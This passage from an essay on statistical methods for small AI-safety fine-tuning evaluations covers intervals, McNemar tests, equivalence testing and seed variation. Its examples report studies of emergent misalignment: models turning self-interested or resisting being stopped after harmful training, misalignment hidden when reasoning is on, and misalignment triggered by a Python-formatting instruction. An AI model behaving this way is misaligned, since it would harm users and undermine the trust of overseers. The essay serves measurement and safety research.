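A uniform prior makes very low failure rates unlikely from the start. It gives a rate below 0.1% only a 0.1% probability, the same as a rate between 50% and 50.1%. This doesn't match the beliefs of a developer who expects about one bad response in 10,000. After no failures in 40 responses, the uniform prior still leads to a 96% probability that the true rate is above 1 in 1,000, and a posterior mean of 2.4%. These figures come almost entirely from the prior, because 40 responses cannot distinguish a rate of 1 in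 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

The lower limit of the interval is also wrong in this case. With no failures, the middle 95% of the posterior starts at 0.06%, and with failures it starts higher. The interval therefore never includes a true rate of 1 in 10,000, so its coverage at that rate is zero. The lowest failure rate that Bowyer and colleagues fixed in their single-model tests was 5%, well above the range where this happens.

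*The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives a better interval for zero counts. Because the posterior is highest at zero and falls from there, the shortest interval containing 95% of it starts at zero. For no failures in n responses, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

which is 7.0% for 40 responses.

The choice of prior also affects the upper limit. With no failures in 30 responses, the limit is 11.2% under the uniform prior and 8.0% under the Jeffreys prior. Brown and colleagues found the Jeffreys limit too low to give good coverage and replaced it with the exact limit, 11.6%. Wilson's interval also has poor coverage at some low rates. With one failure in 40, its lower limit is 0.44%, and if the true rate is just below this, coverage is only about 84%. For zero or one failure, the exact interval is the safest choice because its coverage guarantee holds for every true rate and it is only slightly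 wider.

### An example from 2023

In *LIMA*, an influential early case of alignment with few examples, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Meta model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. They argued that a model learns nearly everything during its original training and that alignment mostly teaches it a style. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, and each was paired with a full or partial refusal.

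To check safety, the team gave the model 30 potentially sensitive prompts from the test set and judged 24 of its responses (80%) safe. The Wilson interval runs from 62.7% to 90.5%, and the exact interval from 61.4% to 92.3%. The data are therefore compatible with a model that responds unsafely to one sensitive prompt in ten, or to more than a third of them.

Ten of the 30 prompts had malicious intent, and the model responded safely to six of them (Wilson interval 31% to 83%). It must have responded safely to 18 of the other 20 (70% to 97%). Zhou and colleagues observed that unsafe responses were more likely when the malicious intent was implicit. That is plausible, but there are too few prompts to establish even a difference between malicious prompts and the rest. Fisher's exact test, which compares two separate groups, gives a p-value of 0.14 for that difference.

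The same problem affects the paper's comparison of familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The model failed on 6 of 50 randomly chosen prompts (12%) and on 4 of 20 that resembled nothing in its training data (20%). Zhou and colleagues noted that the second sample was small, but concluded that performance appeared similar. The Wilson interval for the second failure rate runs from 8% to 42%, so the true rate could be slightly below 12% or more than three times that.

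LIMA's safety figure also has no baseline, so it does not show how much the 13 examples contributed. To measure that, Zhou and colleagues could have given the same 30 prompts to a model trained without those examples and compared the responses prompt by prompt.

### Comparing the same items before and after

The invented study has a baseline. Because the starting model and the fine-tuned model answered the same 40 items, the researcher can sort the items into four groups:

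| | Aligned after | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned before | 28 | 2 |
| Misaligned before | 8 | 2 |

If the researcher ignores the pairing and treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the textbook interval for the 15-point rise runs from −1.3 to 31.3 points. It is better to score each item as +1 if it improved, −1 if it got worse and 0 if it stayed the same, and to apply the textbook formula to these 40 differences. The interval then runs from 0.03 to 29.97 points, which only just excludes zero, so a researcher could report a significant improvement.

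McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant items (those whose result changed), gives a different answer. Its exact version is the study's coin-toss calculation. The probability of two or fewer heads in ten tosses is (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024, and doubling this to cover both directions gives the study's p-value of 0.11.

The two methods disagree mainly because they calculate the standard error differently, as the textbook and Wilson intervals do. The textbook interval takes the observed 15-point rise as given, which reduces the spread of the differences around their average. McNemar's test asks how much the differences would vary if there were no rise. An approximate version of the test uses a bell curve:

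z = (gained − lost)/√(gained + lost)

For 8 gained and 2 lost, z is 1.90 and the p-value is 0.058, also not significant. So the apparent significance came from a formula that tends to be overconfident in small samples. Robert Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson limits of the two rates and allows for their correlation, gives an interval from −0.3 to 30.2 points. The data suggest an improvement but don't rule out no change.

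Real studies produce the same pattern. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) compared how often models rejected flawed problems under two different prompts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 problems with the first prompt and 18 of 20 with the second. It rejected four problems only with the second prompt and one only with the first. This is the same 15-point rise as in the invented study, but with half as many items. The interval runs from −7 to 37 points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.38. In another comparison, the model flagged none of 20 valid problems under either prompt. The study reported an interval of −16 to 16 points for the difference, whereas the textbook formula would have given an interval of zero width.

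Even with large samples, different methods can give conflicting results near the significance threshold. In one comparison in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, the bootstrap interval for an 8-billion-parameter model was just above zero, while the exact McNemar test gave a p-value of 0.0535. The paper reports both, which is good practice. Such a result is borderline regardless of which method is preferred.

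### How many items have to change

McNemar's test depends only on the numbers of items gained and lost, so the smallest significant result is easy to find. If all the changes go the same way, five give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.06, and six give 2/64, or 0.03. Six is therefore the minimum, whether the test has 40 items or 4,000. Each item lost raises the requirement by two:

| Items lost | Fewest gained for p < 0.05, exact test | Fewest gained for p < 0.05, mid-p test |
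|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 (p = 0.031) | 5 (p = 0.031) |
| 1 | 8 (p = 0.039) | 7 (p = 0.039) |
| 2 | 10 (p = 0.039) | 9 (p = 0.039) |
| 3 | 12 (p = 0.035) | 11 (p = 0.035) |

The starting model in the invented study gave ten misaligned responses. Because fine-tuning turned two aligned responses into misaligned ones, it would have had to correct all ten to reach significance on the exact test. If a starting model gives five or fewer misaligned responses, the improvement would not be significant even if fine-tuning corrected all of them.

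The last column shows the mid-p test, a less strict version of the exact test that counts only half the probability of the observed result. Because the number of changed items is a whole number, the exact p-value moves in large steps, and the exact test's real false alarm rate is usually far below 5%. For 8 gained and 2 lost, the mid-p test lowers the p-value from 0.109 to 0.065. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. With 35 to 60 pairs, the false alarm rate averaged 2.1% for the exact test and 3.7% for the mid-p test. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, although in principle it can. The approximate test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never went above 5.4%.

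Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test and advise against ever reporting the exact test. Their first example is a medical study of 21 children, about as many subjects as a small fine-tuning test has items. Two children had overly sensitive airways before a stem cell transplant and eight had them afterwards, because seven developed the condition and one lost it. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039.

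The case for the mid-p test is strong, especially when data are scarce, but the exact test guarantees that the false-positive rate won't exceed the chosen significance level, and reviewers know it better. Choosing between them before seeing the data matters most, because a researcher who runs both on five gains and no losses can report a p-value of either 0.06 or 0.03.

A Bayesian analysis of the same ten changed items, with a uniform prior on the share of changes that are improvements, gives a Beta(9, 3) posterior and a 97% probability that most changes are improvements. This sounds much more convincing than the p-value of 0.11 from the same data. The difference arises partly because the p-value is two-sided and partly because the prior treats a training set that improves 90% of the items it changes as just as likely as one that improves 50%. Anyone who expects most small fine-tuning sets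 to have little effect should find 97% too high.

In their simulations of paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues found that only Bayesian intervals had good coverage in small samples. They recommend one that models the correlation between the two sets of responses. Arawjo reports that this method deteriorates above about 125 items, so it should suit a test with 40 items better than one with several hundred.

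### Software

Researchers do not need to program these calculations themselves. SciPy, a free Python library, calculates Wilson and exact intervals, and Bowyer and colleagues provide a small library for the Bayesian ones. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library, released in July 2026, that takes a table with one row per item and returns a difference, an interval and a p-value. The library includes Wilson and exact intervals, and uses the exact McNemar test when fewer than 25 items changed.

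Another of its tests randomly flips the signs of the differences between the two models, since each sign would be arbitrary if the fine-tuning had no effect. With one response per item, this is equivalent to the exact McNemar test and gives the same p-value of 0.11, apart from a little random error. Unlike McNemar's test, it also works when the researcher averages several responses per item.

Alongside these tests, evalci prints a bootstrap interval, but the bootstrap did badly in both sets of simulations. For the invented study, a simple bootstrap interval runs from 0 to about 30 points, so a user could see an interval that almost excludes zero next to a p-value of 0.11. With a few dozen items, the p-value is more trustworthy than the bootstrap interval, and the researcher should calculate the interval another way.

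Arawjo's library, evalstats, chooses a method automatically from the type of data and the number of items. It does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. With so few, the full list of responses is the most informative thing a researcher can publish.

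## Work out how large an effect the study could have missed

Researchers often want a fine-tuning study to find no change, for example to show that training a model for customer service left its other behaviour alone, or that some precaution prevented emergent misalignment. A p-value above 0.05 does not show that the training had no effect, though write-ups tend to say it does. Suppose fine-tuning turns five of 40 items from aligned to misaligned and improves none. The aligned rate has fallen by 12.5 percentage points, but the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.06, so the researcher could truthfully report "no significant change".

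This mistake is also common outside AI. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, estimates that around half of scientific papers present a non-significant result as no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all relied on a non-significant test. A small study can miss a large effect, so a null result means little until the researcher works out how large an effect the study could have missed.

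### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a study would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, an 80% chance of detection requires a true change of 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. Estimates scatter around the true change, so if the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all studies would miss it. If the true change is 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.80, only 20% miss it. For a 90% chance of detection, the minimum detectable effect is 1.16 times as large.

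In the invented study, ten of the 40 items changed their label. If the training has no real effect, the standard error with that many changes is √(0.25/40), or 7.9 percentage points. The minimum detectable effect is therefore about 22 points, and a difference that large would require nearly all ten changes to go in the same direction.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many items. Detecting small changes in rare behaviour takes especially large samples. Kaplan calculates that telling a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent responses from each model.

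Researchers sometimes calculate power for the change they observed and use it to argue about whether the result is real. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) repeats a long-standing warning against this. Power calculated this way is only the p-value in another form. A result with a p-value of 0.05 always has a calculated power of about 50%, and a non-significant result always has less, so every null result seems to come from too small a study. Power should instead be calculated for an effect size that would matter in practice.

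### How many items to plan for

To plan a before-and-after comparison with one response per item, a researcher needs two numbers. One is d, the expected share of discordant items (those whose result changes). The other is δ, the smallest net change worth detecting. The number of items for 80% power is

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))²/δ²

The first term reflects the spread of results if the training does nothing, which sets the threshold for significance. The second reflects the spread if the change is real. Medical researchers use the same formula to compare two tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi.

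If 20% of items are discordant and the researcher wants to detect a 10-point change, the formula gives about 155 items. About 31 of them would change, 23 in one direction and 8 in the other. Kotawala uses a slightly simpler version, with √(d − δ²) in both places, which gives about 150.

| Discordant items | 5-point change | 10-point change | 15-point change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 312 items | 77 items | impossible |
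| 20% | 626 items | 155 items | 68 items |
| 30% | 940 items | 234 items | 103 items |

The formula assumes the normal-approximation version of McNemar's test. The exact test is stricter and needs roughly a tenth more items in the 155-item case. If the items are related, the researcher should also multiply the total by the design effect.

The hardest number to guess is d, and a pilot is the best way to estimate it. It is rarely close to zero, because the same model can respond differently to the same item. If a model gives an aligned response to an item 80% of the time, two attempts will get different labels 32% of the time. Equal scores do not imply a small d either. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed version of it with less precise weights. The two versions had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128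 of those they got different questions right.

Many power calculators assume that the two models answered separate sets of questions. The default formula in Chandrahas's library evalci does this, and gives a sample size of about 250 items for detecting a rise from 75% to 85%. The library's simulation option allows for some correlation between the models. A worse error is to take the output of a calculator such as G*Power and multiply it by one minus that correlation. In Kotawala's example, this gives 515 items when the correct number is 1,028.

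### A worked design

Kaplan's October 2026 study is a good example of how to plan for small effects and report null results. It tested the open models Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which answers directly.

Kaplan wrote 30 questions, called stems, about self-interest, for example whether a model would take more resources than its task needs. Another 30 were about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. A language model then wrote six paraphrases of each stem, making 180 prompts per topic. A third test used 35 harmful requests from a public collection, without paraphrases. Since paraphrases of one stem tend to get similar answers, Kaplan calculated intervals by resampling whole stems. In the self-interest comparisons, the design effect of the paraphrases ranged from about 1 to 3.

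Kaplan asked each model every prompt twice, so any gap between the two sets of answers must be noise. If the intervals are sound, about 5% of them should wrongly exclude zero. Across 40 model configurations, two intervals did so for self-interest, one for accepting oversight and none for harmful requests. This null test checks whether the intervals account for noise in the responses. It cannot show whether the 30 stems represent the wider topic, because both sets of answers used the same stems. Bootstrap intervals from so few stems also tend to be somewhat too narrow.

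A test that finds no effect should also be able to detect one known to be there. Kaplan therefore fine-tuned the models on known proportions of harmful data. Every training set had the same 6,000 medical questions, but the share with subtly harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The model trained only on correct answers served as the control. This control mattered because, in an exploratory comparison, training Llama on correct advice alone lowered its refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

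The minimum detectable effect depended on the aligned rate, because yes-or-no results vary less near 100%. For self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on (about 95% aligned), and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off (about 85%) and for Llama (about 63%). Detecting a 5-point change in the last two cases would take 50 to 140 stems. For the 35 harmful requests, the smallest change the study could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points. Qwen's refusal rate with reasoning on fell from 87% to 79% after training on correct advice. That drop was within the noise, but the test was too coarse to show that refusals were unaffected.

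More stems would help more than a better judge, since the models' own randomness accounted for most of the noise.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to withstand a large amount of harmful training. Kaplan detected no change in self-interest at any dose up to 75%, including in a second training run at 75%. The same fine-tuned models gave very different results when Kaplan switched their reasoning off. The table shows the change in the aligned rate for self-interest relative to the control, in percentage points.

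| Share of harmful answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not trained | not trained | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The model trained on 75% harmful data showed no detectable change with reasoning on but a 30-point drop with reasoning off, even though its weights were the same in both tests. On medical questions held out from training, it gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Kaplan also found that the model's internal activations had moved 71% of the way to their position in the fully harmful model, measured along a direction associated with power-seeking. The training had therefore changed the weights, even though the change was undetectable in the answers the model gave after reasoning.

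In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, allowing only 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word) reduced the drop from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots also seemed to reduce the drop, though by less and with more uncertainty. Less than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so the model does not appear to have reasoned its way to a bad intention and then concealed it. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning restores the effect of the model's original safety training. Kaplan's experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

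Even the null result with reasoning on depended on how the experiment handled replies that ran out of tokens. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded these replies and asked the question again. When a later experiment instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drop of about 4 points was detectable at the 75% dose. The main comparison also used different servers for the two models, which could shift results by up to about 3 points.

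A null result therefore holds only for the setting tested. Companies often shorten or disable a model's reasoning to save money, so a test with full reasoning may be a poor guide to the product people use. In another null result, Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the original Qwen's prompt and detected no change in its self-interest answers. Kaplan tried this only with reasoning on, so the result may not hold with reasoning off.

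*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from emergent misalignment, using GPT-4o models fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of responses to the usual eight questions were misaligned. When an added instruction told the model to format its answer as Python code, the rate was 22% for models trained on 20% insecure code and 25% for those trained on 90%. Sampling more responses to the original questions would have narrowed the interval around a rate near zero, but it would not have revealed the higher rates under the Python instruction.

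### How to test for equivalence

No finite study can show that a change is exactly zero. It can show that the change is too small to matter, provided that somebody has said what would matter. The standard method, which Lakens sets out, comes from drug research, where a company may need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. It has four steps:

1. Before collecting data, choose the equivalence bound, the smallest change that would matter. Suppose this is 5 percentage points in either direction.
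2. Measure the change and its standard error.
3. Run two one-sided tests. The first assumes that the true change is a fall of 5 points or more, and the second that it is a rise of 5 points or more.
4. Conclude that the change is within the bound only if both p-values are below 0.05.

Checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at one end.

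Two of Kaplan's results show the difference this makes. At 75% harmful data with reasoning on, the estimated change was −1.2 points, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to 0.9. The whole interval lies within the 5-point bound, so equivalence holds for that test. At 25% harmful data with reasoning off, the estimated change was −4.7 points, with an interval from −9.2 to 0.3. Neither change was significant, but the second result is compatible with a fall of 9 points. The p-value against a fall of 5 points or more, calculated from the interval, is about 0.46, which is far too high to rule out such a fall.

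For such results, Kaplan reports the smallest bound each would satisfy, here 2.9 and 9.2 points, so readers can apply their own standard. However, Kaplan calculated these figures after the experiments and had not set the 5-point bound beforehand. The 2.9-point figure also leaves out the differences between servers.

A change can be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether the software around a model, such as a program that lets it work in steps, affects its safety scores. The study set a bound of 2 points, the smallest difference its researchers thought could affect a decision to deploy. One kind of software had a statistically significant overall effect that was within this bound. When the results were separated by test, only 4 of 12 comparisons met the bound.

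If a researcher cares only about harm, one test is enough. The question is then whether the data rule out a fall larger than the bound, and any improvement is welcome. With a true change of zero, the number of items for 80% power is

n = (2.49√d/bound)² for one direction

n = (2.93√d/bound)² for both directions

With 20% discordant items and a 5-point bound, a study needs 495 items to test one direction and about 685 to test both. Singh uses the smaller number for the two-sided procedure, but Lakens's calculation shows that it needs the larger one because both tests have to succeed. With 495 items, they would both succeed only about 60% of the time. If the true change is not exactly zero, the study needs even more items. With 40 items and the same share of discordant items, the narrowest two-sided bound with 80% power is about 21 points, so a study of that size can rule out only very large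 changes.

The method's weak point is the choice of bound, because a wide enough bound makes almost any result count as equivalence. Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has the resources to detect when no practical standard exists. That is reasonable for a psychology experiment, but in a safety test it lets the researcher with the least data set the loosest standard. The bound should instead depend on how the model will be used. If a model handles a million sensitive requests, a 2-percentage-point fall in the aligned rate means 20,000 more bad responses. Researchers still rarely set the bound in advance. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none had set a numerical bound beforehand.

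### When is a checkpoint safe?

Schreiber and Goldstein propose preventing emergent misalignment by stopping training early. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model), they compared a model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. They called the latest checkpoint where this comparison gave a p-value of 0.05 or more "safe". In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task by that checkpoint. They conclude that emergent misalignment is avoidable.

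The rule treats a failure to detect harm as evidence of safety, so a less sensitive test passes more checkpoints. With ten prompts instead of 240, almost every checkpoint would pass. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues found the same flaw in *Replication of null results* (2024), which examined large replication projects that counted two non-significant results as a successful replication. Studies with small enough samples can virtually always meet that criterion.

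Schreiber and Goldstein's results at the end of training show how the threshold can mislead. On their 10-point alignment scale, the first run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a gap of 1.34 points between the insecure and secure versions, with a p-value of 0.205. Qwen3-235B had a gap of 1.02 points and a p-value below 0.001. Only the smaller gap therefore counted as emergent misalignment. The p-value for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base implies a standard error of about 1.06, so the 95% interval for its gap runs from about −0.7 to 3.4, which includes the 3.06-point gap in the first run of DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the paper's two clearest cases. The minimum detectable effect was about 3 points for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and less than 0.9 for Qwen3-235B, so a "safe" result could miss a much larger effect in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base.

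Searching through checkpoints makes this worse. Even if the test has 80% power at each checkpoint, it misses a real effect 20% of the time, and a single miss ends the search. Correcting the standard errors would probably make the rule declare more checkpoints safe. The 720 responses behind each comparison come from related prompts, so the correct standard errors are probably larger, which would raise the p-values. Under an equivalence test, larger standard errors would make it harder to declare a checkpoint safe.

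Some of the evidence for early stopping does not depend on this rule. In the first run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the estimated gap stayed close to zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. This is good evidence that stopping early reduced the harm in that run, but it does not show how much harm remained.

To justify the word "safe", a researcher would have to set a bound in advance, such as half a point on the 10-point scale, and show that the upper end of the 90% interval for the gap lies below it. If the true gap were zero, the study would need a standard error of about 0.2 to have an 80% chance of showing this. A model as noisy as DeepSeek-V3.1-Base would need roughly 28 times as much data, assuming the extra prompts are as independent as the existing ones. Qwen3-235B would need at most two and a half times as much. The final test should use new prompts, because the search favours checkpoints that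 happened to look good on the old ones. It should also be repeated for each training run, since the last safe checkpoint for Qwen3-235B came at step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other.

Even then, the checkpoint would only be about as aligned as a model trained on secure code, which may also have become less aligned. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, the DeepSeek-V3.1 model trained on secure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time without any hostile instructions. A claim of safety therefore also needs a comparison with the starting model, or a limit on the misalignment rate itself.

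The researcher would also have to repeat the test in other settings where people might use the model. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave Qwen3-235B instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time. The fully trained version was only slightly worse, at 52% to 53%, and the version trained on secure code gave them 21% to 27% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that, for that model, early stopping suppressed the misalignment but did not prevent it from forming.

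## Repeat the training run and vary the training set

In two training runs of Qwen3-235B that differed only in their seed, the last checkpoint to pass Schreiber and Goldstein's safety rule came twice as late in one run as in the other. A researcher with only one of these runs could not have discovered this by writing more test questions, because they would all have tested the same run.

### One model is one observation of the training set

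Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, split the variance of a model's test score into two parts:

variance of the score = variance between training runs + variance from the test items

Averaging over several training runs, each tested on its own items, divides both the variance between runs and the variance from sampling test items by the number of runs. Adding test items reduces only the item-sampling variance.

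Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 3 percentage points and the true misalignment rate is about 20%. With one run and 40 independent items, the standard error is 7.0 points. With 400 items it falls to 3.6, and with 4,000 to 3.1, but no number of items can bring it below 3. Five runs with 400 items each give a standard error of 1.6, using half as many responses as one run with 4,000 items.

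Most researchers give every run the same test items. If the items are unusually provocative, they raise the misalignment rate in all the runs, so the differences between runs do not reveal the problem. An interval calculated from those differences therefore covers the average effect of the training on that test, not on similar tests. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which looked for lost abilities after alignment training, deals with this by calculating one interval from its eight seeds and another by resampling the test items.

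Either training or testing can be the larger source of error. Nadaf trained a model on insecure code for 180 steps with three seeds and got misalignment rates of 4.25%, 1.75% and 2.75%. Resampling the questions gave an interval of 0.25% to 11.75% for the first run alone, so more questions would have helped more than more seeds. Seeds mattered more in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), which measured whether training a model's style also made its answers more stereotyped. The measure rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 points with three seeds, a spread of 0.68 points, while retesting one of the models changed it by only 0.01 points.

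### How much runs differ

Fraser and colleagues studied this variation by fine-tuning two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two collections of harmless questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. Each collection had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. The researchers trained each model on each collection five times with different seeds. Each run lasted five epochs (passes through the fine-tuning set), and they saved a checkpoint after every epoch. Together with a set of control runs, this produced 150 checkpoints. They tested the checkpoints on 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and a judge labelled each request as fulfilled or refused.

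The widest gap the researchers found was for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, where one run fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%. Five draws from a normal distribution span 2.3 standard deviations on average, so this 9-point gap suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points between runs. That is probably too high for a typical case, because it is based on the widest gap. Randomness in the responses also accounts for part of the gap, but with 440 requests it would produce an average span of less than 5 points by itself. The runs still differed somewhat at temperature zero, where the responses do not vary.

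The direction of the effect was much more stable than its size. Fine-tuning made both models substantially more harmful with both collections, so even one run would probably have revealed the problem. Smaller effects were less reliable. Llama's average harmfulness was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the results for individual seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run might have concluded otherwise.

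By contrast, the results of Kaplan's repeated fine-tunes on harmful medical advice agreed within their intervals. Those intervals were several points wide, so moderate differences could have gone undetected. If the standard deviation between runs were 4 points, two runs would differ by less than 5 points 62% of the time. Kaplan repeated several fine-tunes, so the agreement is less likely to be a coincidence, but two seeds for each are too few to measure the variation between runs.

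The studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, all three runs produced models that reasoned entirely in Greek at similar length (132 to 152 words), yet their accuracy varied by 7.7 points. The training examples demonstrated the language and length directly, whereas accuracy was more of a side effect. Harmfulness was also a side effect in Fraser and colleagues' experiment. This can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because Kaplan's questions about self-interest were not in the medical training data either. Kaplan's results with reasoning on may also have varied less because the aligned rate was close to 100%.

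Seed variation also seems to depend on the size of the fine-tuning set. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a text classifier on different fractions of the same data. Four runs on all of the data had accuracies between 86.8% and 86.9%, while two runs on a fifth of the data differed by more than 2 points. That is only one pair of runs, but it suggests that an estimate of seed variation from a study with much more training data may be too low for a smaller study.

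### What a few runs can establish

The 95% interval for an average over n runs is

average ± t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation between the runs and t comes from the t-distribution, which allows for the fact that s is itself an estimate. The value of t is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three and 2.8 for five.

| Runs | Half-width of the 95% interval | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | Lowest p-value, two groups of this size |
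|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0s | 0.4s to 32s | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2.5s | 0.5s to 6.3s | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.6s | 0.6s to 3.7s | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.2s | 0.6s to 2.9s | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.8s | 0.7s to 2.0s | 0.0002 |

The third run brings the biggest improvement. With only two, the true standard deviation could be 32 times the observed one, so close agreement between two seeds is weak evidence that a result is stable. The Korean model's three results average 0.82 points with a standard deviation of 0.37, which gives an interval from −0.08 to 1.73. All three results moved in the same direction, but the interval just includes zero. *Off-Target Effects* sensibly reports the range of the three results instead of presenting any one of them as the effect.

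The last column is for a permutation test, which compares two groups of runs without assuming a normal distribution. If the two fine-tuning sets have the same effect, the labels on the runs are arbitrary. Six runs can form two groups of three in 20 ways. Two of these give the most extreme result, one in each direction, where every run in one group scores above every run in the other. The p-value therefore cannot go below 2/20, or 0.10, however large the difference. With four runs in each group, it can go as low as 2/70, or about 0.03.

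A t-test can give a smaller p-value when comparing three runs with three others, but only by assuming that results from different seeds follow a bell curve. One run in the Greek study scored far below the other two, which makes that assumption look doubtful, but three runs are too few to check it.

To plan the number of runs, a researcher can use a formula from *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026). With 80% power, the minimum detectable effect for a comparison of two conditions is

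2.8 × s × √(2/n)

with n runs per condition. If s is 4 points, five runs per condition can detect a difference of about 7 points, and a 5-point difference takes about ten. The Greek study estimated that it would need about 11 runs per condition to confirm its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Seed variation was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training method that it tested.

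The formula is optimistic for very few runs because it treats s as known. A pilot with three runs can easily underestimate s and lead to a main study that is too small. Knopov and Shvai found that using an upper confidence limit for the variance instead of the pilot's estimate largely avoids this problem. They developed their method after an experiment with two runs each of two ways to train an image model. The results were close, but an equivalence test could not confirm that the two methods were equivalent. Their later simulations showed that two runs per method had about a 3% chance of passing that test. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

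Schreiber and Goldstein handled seed variation differently. They called emergent misalignment "consistent" if it was significant on both seeds and "inconsistent" if on only one. Under this rule, low power looks the same as variation between runs. If a real effect is the same size in both runs and each run has a 50% chance of detecting it, half of all models will look inconsistent. Publishing the two estimates and their difference would be more informative.

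Error bars also need care because papers define them differently. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) shows one standard deviation either side of the average of three seeds, so a 95% interval would be about two and a half times as wide. An Anthropic figure about training models on the reasons behind desired behaviour shows one standard error over four seeds. Such a bar contains the true average only about 61% of the time, and a 95% interval would be more than three times as wide. Other papers have no error bars for seeds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports one training run for each of 104 combinations of model and dataset, and notes that its intervals leave out variation between runs. If the standard deviation between runs were 4 points, seed noise would add only 0.4 points to the standard error of the average over all 104 combinations, but 5.7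 points to that of a comparison between two of them. One run per combination is therefore reasonable for studying broad patterns but poor for ranking individual models.

Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models. Cost is an obstacle to repeating runs of large models, but less so when the fine-tuning set is small. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to train GPT-4o-mini for five epochs on the 14,624 Alpaca examples. At the same rate, training on 200 examples of similar length would cost about 24 cents.

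### A small training set is a sample

Repeating a training run with different seeds still tests only one set of examples. If the researcher in the invented study trained ten models on the same 200 admissions of error, the average would be a very precise estimate of the effect of those 200 conversations, but another 200 might have worked better or not at all. The peculiarities of individual examples tend to average out in a large set, but in a set of 50, a few unusually emphatic examples or one repeated phrase can make up a noticeable share of what the model learns.

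Suppose the true effects of different sets on the same theme have a standard deviation of 4 points, and runs on the same set have one of 3. A researcher who can afford six runs could divide them as follows:

| Design | True standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|
| 1 set, 6 runs | 4.2 points |
| 3 sets, 2 runs each | 2.6 points |
| 6 sets, 1 run each | 2.0 points |

Six different sets give the most precise average. Using only one set is also misleading, because the six results would differ only through the seed. The researcher would calculate a standard error of about 1.2 points, less than a third of the correct figure. Using two runs per set makes the average somewhat less precise but lets the researcher estimate how much of the variation comes from the examples and how much from the seed.

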